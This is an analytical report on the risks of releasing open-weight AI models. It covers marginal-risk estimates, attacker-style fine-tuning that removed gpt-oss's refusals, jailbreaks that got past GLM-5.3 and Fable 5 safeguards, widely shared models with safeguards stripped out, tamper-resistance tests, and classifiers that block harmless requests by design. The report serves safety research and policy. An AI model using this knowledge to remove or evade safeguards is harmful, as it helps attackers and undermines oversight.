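Here pᵢ is the probability of harm i over some period if the developer keeps the weights private, pᵢ′ is the probability if it publishes them, and hᵢ is the size of the harm. Σ means adding up the results for every threat.

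Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release raises the yearly chance of a $50 million fraud from 40% to 45%. That adds $2.5 million a year in expected losses. If it also raises the yearly chance of a $1 trillion pandemic from 0.010% to 0.011%, that adds another $10 million, although the change in probability is too small to measure. People who agree about fraud can therefore still disagree about a release, because most of the expected loss may come from the pandemic risk, which they know least about.

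A term can also be negative, if the release helps defenders more than attackers. If the release would make an attack larger as well as more likely, hᵢ changes too, so one has to compare probability times size before and after the release.

The hardest choice in estimating added risk is which baseline to compare the release with. A model may add a lot of risk compared with web search and almost none compared with the best existing open model. If the baseline is a hosted model of equal ability, the added risk depends on how well the host's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues insist on checking those safeguards, because a hosted model that anyone can jailbreak isn't much safer than an open one.

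### The moving baseline

Most developers compare a new model with what is already public, but each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Five releases, each slightly more useful to attackers than the one before, could together add much more risk than any single comparison would show.

| Release | Yearly chance of a serious attack before | Chance after | Rise from this release | Rise since the start |
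|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 12% | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 14% | 16% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 4 | 16% | 18% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 18% | 20% | 2 points | 10 points |

Each of the five developers can truthfully report a rise of two percentage points. If the rule allows any rise under three points, all five may publish, and the chance of an attack doubles.

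Refusing to release a model changes little when an equally capable one is already public. An attacker who can't download one will download the other, while honest users lose a useful product. This common argument holds for a sixth model that is no better than the fifth, but it doesn't justify the five releases in the table, because each of them went beyond what people could already get.

Developers can stretch this argument to cover an equally capable model that a competitor is about to publish. In that case, withholding their own model only delays the added risk. If the competitor is three months behind, holding back a release that adds two points of risk a year avoids about half a point. That may still be worthwhile if the potential harm is very large, particularly if defenders use the three months well. But if every developer justifies releasing a model by what the others are about to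 release, none of them has a reason to wait.

Two models can also have equal scores without being equally useful to an attacker. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using hacking tasks that both the hosted Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro solved every time. Opus cost $12.50 per task at list prices and DeepSeek cost $0.28. That difference would matter to a criminal trying the same attack on thousands of targets.

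### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

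*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff took the role of an attacker. They assumed the attacker had expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and could further train a finished model but not build one like it from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests. Afterwards it refused almost none and was about as capable as before. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology, using a web browser and a collection of specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find mistakes inserted by another model. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which the player has to break into a deliberately flawed program. They again gave the model a browser, but blocked websites that contained the solutions.

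The main hosted comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. The biology comparison used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a hosted model. The open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
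| Biology, run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the best, but often by little |
| Biology, run with the nonprofit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Hacking | No better on any test | Not compared |

In biology, the model did very well on written questions and beat the estimated score of human experts on some of them. It remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. On a test of practical know-how, Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below o3, while Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned version scored one point above o3. Both differences are too small to matter much.

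The hacking results were weaker still. Without hints, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss broke into any of the study's five simulated networks. Extra training made little difference because the model mostly failed in ordinary ways, such as wasting time or giving up on a good idea too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

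OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. The company was judging its own product, and some of its choices could have affected the result. It did not fine-tune the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But OpenAI used fairly little training data and simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of the model. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous work.

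I find the study more convincing on hacking than on biology. The hacking score was zero on every network, so the conclusion could hold even if the tests were off by a fair amount. In biology, gpt-oss came close to o3, so a smaller error could change the conclusion.

 

Because the baseline for marginal risk moves, Wallace and colleagues also advised developers to consider absolute risk, so that open models don't reach High through a series of small steps without anyone noticing. They wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as weights that resist harmful training.

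### How far open models trail hosted ones

The reply that an equally capable model is already public depends on how good open-weight models are, and by late 2026 they were not far behind hosted ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the release of a model's weights and the first day a publicly available hosted model had scored at least as high on a general index of ability. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November.

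Kimi K3 alarmed many Americans because it seemed to have closed the gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building the visible part of websites. It was much less impressive at hacking. For their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

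The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was built to be breakable, so this doesn't mean that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank.

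Open models improved quickly after that. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Five months after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few partners, anyone could download a model that matched it on these tests.

Other measurements give somewhat different gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of task a model can complete, using data from the evaluator METR. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

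| Measured by | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
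| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the spread is real. A model can be three months behind at one thing and seven at another, and open models seem to do worse on long attacks than on short exercises. Developers may also prepare their models for well-known tests. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practice, and guessed that it was six months behind overall. Interconnects put the gap at three to five months. The lowest estimate came from Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought it was down to weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

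The gap also depends on how it is calculated, because open and hosted models rarely have exactly the same score. Suppose hosted models scored 52 in January and 58 in April, and an open model scores 55 in July. The gap is six months counting from the weaker hosted model and three months counting from the stronger one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through the scores, which here gives four and a half months. Raschka counts from the first hosted model that did at least as well, so his figures tend to be low. A gap also grows by a day every day until the next open release, so Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 even though the model hadn't changed.

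Estimates of up to a year are mostly older or measure a different gap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) repeats a figure of 6 to 12 months from research published in 2024 and 2025. The gap was wider then. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, puts it at nearly ten months in December 2024. Zhang attributes a similar range to Epoch AI, but the 2025 Epoch AI study he seems to have in mind was about models small enough to run on a home graphics card, which trail further behind than a very large model like Kimi K3.

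All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so they probably understate the lead of the best hosted models. The risk of misuse, however, depends on when an ability becomes available without working safeguards. For example, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI, and they concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the release significantly increased what attackers could do.

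That conclusion is plausible even allowing for the rivalry, because CAISI also found that GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than any other open-weight model. Since no equal open model was available, Z.AI could not argue that withholding GLM-5.3 would have changed nothing. It could still argue that the model helps defenders, which Fasano and colleagues accept.

### Trials with people

Marginal risk depends on what people can do with a model, which tests of the model alone don't show. Researchers measure this in uplift trials, which compare participants given a model with participants given only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cited two such studies from 2024, neither of which found that language models significantly increased access to the information needed for a biological attack. They added that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

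Later trials found large effects on written and computer-based tasks. In 2025 Anthropic had participants draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, so the exact ratio is uncertain. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

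*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which language models gave novices no clear advantage in laboratory work. The 153 participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The model users did better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, but the difference could have been chance. A combined estimate put the model users' success on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the control group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

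The laboratory trial is the better guide to what a novice could have done in mid-2025, because making a pathogen takes laboratory work as well as correct answers. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and models have improved a lot since. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that models already outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues add that several companies put extra safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

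Results for novices are also weak evidence of how much a model would help trained biologists or state laboratories, which need different help. In hacking, the model can carry out much of the attack itself, so a simulated break-in resembles a real one more closely than a biology quiz resembles a real biological attack.

None of these trials directly measures what an open release adds, because the control groups had internet access but not the best open model already available. A trial to measure this would give one group the existing open model and another the new one, with refusals removed from both models. If the two groups did equally well, the new release would add little, even if both did four times better than people with a search engine.

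## Whether safeguards survive once weights are public

Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes how a model responds but doesn't remove dangerous knowledge from its weights, so anyone who downloads the model can train it further until it stops refusing. Safeguards that keep this knowledge out of the published weights are more promising, but researchers have tested them mainly on small models.

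### Why refusals are easier to undo than ignorance

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first phase of training, on huge amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model not to use some of that knowledge. Undoing refusal training only requires restoring an ability the model already had. If the model never learned the subject, a person has to teach it to the model, which takes suitable texts, more computing power and some expertise.

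Developers can also try to delete knowledge from a model after pretraining, which researchers call unlearning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a few steps of hostile training defeat current unlearning methods. It adds that models aren't organised in a way that makes a subject easy to remove afterwards.

Even harmless fine-tuning can damage safeguards such as circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal calculations when it deals with a dangerous topic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) found that this protection quickly wore off when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that adapts a protected model to legal drafting could therefore weaken the protection without meaning to.

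Safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers, are even easier to avoid, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's own account of the study it took part in, argues that refusals and input filters can plausibly work only when people reach a model through an interface that the developer monitors.

### How common altered models are

Few people need to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because others have already published altered copies. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper said that searching Hugging Face for two common labels turned up about 7,000 models deliberately altered to remove safeguards.

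The count shows that altered models are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how much harm they do. Many of the 7,000 may be compressed or slightly modified versions of the same few originals. The search relied on labels, so it could have included models whose alteration failed or made them less capable, and it missed any that people altered in private or uploaded under another name. The count also doesn't show why people download these models. Some want to write violent fiction or study safeguards, and others want help with a crime.

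There is better evidence of harm from image generators. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against online child sexual abuse material. The charity found that offenders prefer open models for making such images. The models run offline on the offender's own device, where others have little chance of detecting the crime.

Some models hardly need altering. Kimi K3, for example, attempted attacks in the British and American tests despite its safeguards.

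### How researchers measure tamper resistance

Researchers measure tamper resistance by attacking the safeguard themselves. They choose a test of dangerous knowledge, train the protected model on relevant texts, and repeat the test at intervals. The safeguard has failed once the model scores about as well as one that never had it. Researchers measure the amount of training in tokens or steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. They also test the model's general ability, since a safeguard could prevent misuse by making the model useless.

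Some developers of safeguards train models to resist tampering by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the model so that the attacks achieve less. Casper and colleagues note that each method has prepared models for only a narrow range of attacks. The methods that last longest also tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

The inventors of a defence often report that it survives thousands of steps, but it usually does much worse when somebody else tests it. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. It offers a common set of tests and applies them to 21 open-weight models, using nine kinds of tampering. Defences added after pretraining largely failed. Ordinary post-training also seemed to have opposite effects on resistance in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, so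 a result for one family may not hold for another.

### What the "Deep Ignorance" study found

O'Brien and his colleagues at EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried filtering the training data instead. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

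The filter used a list of technical terms drawn from 24,453 scientific documents. The strong version removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weak version did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed suspicious documents to a classifier, which let about half through. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

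The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When the models had to complete a statement without a list of possible answers, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge and reasoning outside biology. But the filter removed about one document in twelve, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that many of these were harmless.

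The researchers then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models learned some of the missing material but still scored well below the unfiltered one. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had quickly undone circuit breaking, didn't restore the missing knowledge.

Filtering did not help when the missing facts were in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when each question came with its summary. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the summaries, but none of the defences held when the models were both trained further and given the documents.

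This is a serious weakness now that many models can search the web. A model that knows nothing about a subject may be worse at finding and judging sources, as human novices are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, the study's lead author, thought the weakness mattered little, because anyone who had the documents could read them without a model. O'Brien (2026) writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he was wrong. He already knew how to code, yet AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock helped him enormously. An attacker with the right documents could benefit in the same way.

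### Why the reported figures differ so much

In his talk, Casper said that the best methods usually resist only "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of hostile training. He is also a lead author of the study that reports 10,000. The two figures are compatible because the lower one covers defences that developers add after pretraining, when the model already has the knowledge, while the higher one is for filtering the data before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as resistant as the later defences they compared it with.

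The figures also come from different kinds of test. Casper and colleagues put the record for later defences at several hundred steps, counting only independent tests. O'Brien and colleagues tested their own filter, and later defences have often looked much stronger in their inventors' tests than in independent ones.

Even 10,000 steps is not much protection in absolute terms. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands. They think getting good training material would be harder. The documents and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to create, so an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. That would stop many individuals but not a state or a well-funded group.

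Some public descriptions of the study overstated its results. In a University of Oxford press release, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Further training did give the model some of the missing knowledge, though much less than the unfiltered model had. O'Brien now worries that the paper was too optimistic and that companies treat filtering as a complete solution.

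### Other evidence on filtering

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. In 2025 Anthropic removed the documents it scored as most harmful from a model's training data. The model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on standard tests. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that this was ineffective.

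Companies rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why some filters work better than others. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who co-wrote "Deep Ignorance", told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. They have commercial reasons for this and also worry about copyright claims.

Filtering is already common in models trained on biological sequences rather than ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and those of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. The paper measures a filter's durability by the computing power needed to restore the lost ability, which is easier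 to convert into a cost for the attacker than a number of training steps.

Filtering may also become more effective as models grow. The same paper cites experiments on language models with up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. But the best open models have more than a thousand times as many weights, and O'Brien expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models become more capable. A model that reasons well may be able to work out some of what its developer removed.

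### Keeping dangerous knowledge in removable parts

A filtered model can't help a vaccine researcher with the material its developer removed. To serve both that researcher and the public, a developer would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method called GRAM, which AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM stores each kind of sensitive knowledge in a separate part of one model, so the developer can delete that part before publishing the weights.

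GRAM adds small modules to the layers of an ordinary model, one for each sensitive subject. Training on general text updates the shared weights as usual. Training on text about viruses, for example, uses both the shared weights and the virology module, and always updates the module. In the main experiment, only about half of the batches of specialised text updated the shared weights. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and deleting the module removes that knowledge.

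To measure the result, Roland and colleagues ask how much training an ordinary model would need to predict text on the removed subject equally well:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to match the altered model ÷ the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means the altered model has lost nothing, and 0 means perfect removal. In a small test on children's stories, the ratio for one removed topic was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. Neither is close to 0, partly because a model can predict much of any text from general knowledge of language.

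The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Because the developer can switch each module on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering. GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject, with a ratio of 0.60 against 0.85. This is useful because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly. In models of up to 5 billion weights, GRAM still performed about as well as filtering, and both removed knowledge more effectively as the models grew.

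The tests of tamper resistance were much weaker than those in "Deep Ignorance".

| Defence | Further training in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Methods applied after pretraining | Dozens to several hundred steps, in outsiders' tests | Usually failed |
| Filtering, tested by O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens | Some knowledge returned, but much less than in an unfiltered model |
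| GRAM, tested by Roland and colleagues | About 0.5 million tokens | Resisted about as well as filtering |

O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text as Roland and colleagues. Roland and colleagues say that their test represents a limited attacker and that more training would probably restore part of the knowledge. They measured how well the models predict text rather than what they can do, and they don't know how refusal training and other later stages would affect the separation. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so.

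Other researchers are trying to separate hazardous knowledge from the rest in models that already exist. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes adding new parts to a trained model, moving hazardous knowledge into them, and removing them before release, which would spare the developer a new pretraining run. But *Pristine Models* (2026) found that unsafe knowledge separates poorly unless the training method explicitly controls where it goes. After deleting a part labelled "virology", a developer would therefore still have to check that the knowledge had left the rest of the model.

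### The AI Security Institute's list of measures

In August 2025 the AI Security Institute rated the measures available for open-weight models, based on its technical researchers' best guesses. It considered two especially important: curating the training data to make a model less dangerous, and auditing the model with full access to its weights to assess the danger that remains.

| Measure | The institute's view |
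|---|---|
| Curating training data | Among the two most important, but hard to do accurately on web-sized datasets |
| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Attackers can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples |
| Tracing a model's origins | People can get around it with some effort, but it can still help, as fingerprints do in a criminal investigation |
| Marking AI-generated content | People can remove the marks, but they help researchers study how the content spreads |
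| Filters and monitoring tools released with the model | Trivial to disable, but useful against accidents and unsophisticated users |
| Full-access audits | Among the two most important, and should include hostile fine-tuning |
| Documentation | Helps outsiders study the model and its effects |
| Staged release and customer checks | Let the developer watch how people use the model before full release |
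| Withdrawing or replacing a model | Can't undo the release, but can slow the model's spread |
| Not publishing a high-risk model's weights | A strong defence against many of the risks |

The institute helped produce "Deep Ignorance", so it had a stake in the measure it rated highly. Its reasoning is still sound, since most of the other measures depend on the user's cooperation or only help to trace the damage. But the ratings predate Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and rely partly on results from far smaller models.

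### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, list 16 technical problems that nobody has solved.

| Area | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter many languages, images and very large datasets; when dangerous abilities emerge from harmless data |
| Training methods | How to make unlearning last; how to teach a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information it finds |
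| Tests of altered models | How to build common benchmarks; which alterations represent the worst case; how to choose attacks and defences to test; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to publish part of a model without letting attackers reconstruct the rest; how to make such a model fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption could restrict its use |
| Tracing | How to make hidden markers survive alteration; how to work out which model came from which; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

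Developers rarely report using even the methods that exist. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. The developers of six mentioned curating data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported testing the effects of harmful fine-tuning, for gpt-oss. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Some companies may have done more than they documented, but customers and regulators have no way to know.

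### Whether filtering can work for hacking

Filtering seems to work best for precise knowledge that appears in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why it reduced knowledge of biological threats, while other researchers found that removing offensive text did not reliably make models safer. Hacking depends partly on precise knowledge, such as how a particular attack works, but also on reading code carefully and noticing where it could fail. Every good programmer needs that skill, so a developer can't filter it out without making the model worse at programming.

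Moonshot tried filtering on a large scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to hacking from the model's training text and practice exercises, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, and O'Brien calls these results "pretty weak".

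Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim is modest because a model can match the best hosted models without extending the frontier.

Restoring hacking skills is probably also easier than restoring knowledge of biological threats. Good training material on biology is expensive, whereas public records of software flaws are free to read, and a computer can check whether an exploit works by running it. *CyberFactory* (2026) turned such records into training exercises for a Qwen 3.5 model, which raised its score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 28.5 points to 58.1%, 14.8 points above GLM-5.2. The project was meant to help defenders. It used an ordinary model, so it doesn't measure how quickly someone could undo Moonshot's filter, but it shows that suitable material is freely available and that a model can learn a lot from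 it.

Modular training has not solved the problem either. The researchers trained GRAM's cybersecurity module on research papers, then deleted the module and measured how well the model could predict similar papers. A model could do badly on that test and still find flaws in code. Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

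O'Brien still sees filtering as a possible way to limit hacking. He once expected it to be difficult in biology too, and he thinks a method that preserved ordinary programming skills would be very valuable. Until someone demonstrates one, developers have better grounds for relying on filtering to limit a model's biological knowledge than its hacking ability. In both cases, the model remains unsafe against someone who can supply what was filtered out.

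## How well safeguards on hosted models work and what they cost users

Users of a hosted model can't switch off its safety classifiers, but the classifiers let some dangerous requests through. They also block some harmless ones, which can keep a biologist or a security engineer from using the best available model for ordinary work.

### How a classifier sorts requests

A developer trains a safety classifier on examples of requests to allow and requests to block. The classifier gives each new request a score for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks every request that scores above it.

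Some harmless requests look more suspicious than some harmful ones, so no threshold for blocking requests separates the two perfectly. A lower threshold stops more misuse but blocks more honest users, and a higher one does the opposite.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that users send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones would block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the blocked requests would be harmful. The table compares this invented example with two others.

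| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Medium | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Low | 100 | 0 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Moving from the medium threshold to the low one stops one more harmful request and blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. This would clearly not be worthwhile if the harmful request were for a scam email, but it might be if the request were for help with a pandemic virus. Developers therefore have good reason to set different thresholds for different subjects.

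The share of blocks that are correct also depends on what proportion of requests are harmful. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the medium setting would block 9,900 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones, so half of its blocks would be correct.

A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts is less effective against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a host that notices dozens of blocked requests can close the account before one succeeds. Classifiers therefore work much better when the host also monitors its users. Partly for this reason, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, and it admitted that the policy had "real costs" for its relations with them.

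### The safety margin around Fable 5

Anthropic divides requests related to hacking into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 at its July return |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
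| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic calls the blocked part of the third category, along with some benign requests, a safety margin. These requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic blocks them, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin makes it harder to pass off a harmful request as a slightly suspicious one. It also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, which may only unblock requests inside the margin.

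Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. It expected the false positives to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model, initially Opus 4.8, so the user usually gets a weaker answer instead of none.

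### Three weeks without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to prompt it that bypassed some of its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *AI #173*, by thezvi, reports that Amazon told the Trump administration about this. Officials called Dario Amodei, who tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down. They later complained that he had not taken the matter seriously enough.

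On 12 June, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone but kept its older models online.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was a poor reason to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It said every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases of frontier models.

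Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the evidence with the government and Amazon and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could also write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong incentive to get its product back, so its findings deserve some caution. But it named the models, so Amazon or the government can easily check the claim.

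Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the safeguards resist other techniques. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, staff at CAISI, the American government's testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

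The government lifted the last of the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the conditions in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

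### What critics made of the order

The administration feared that foreign military or intelligence agencies would misuse the most advanced models. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers focused instead on Washington's power to shut off access, which they called a "kill switch".

Other critics thought Anthropic had invited the order by warning for months that Mythos was too dangerous for the public. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that a government will eventually believe a firm that describes its product as a munition. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" and pointed out that the administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes both men and adds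 that some observers saw the order as the latest punishment in a long quarrel between the administration and the company.

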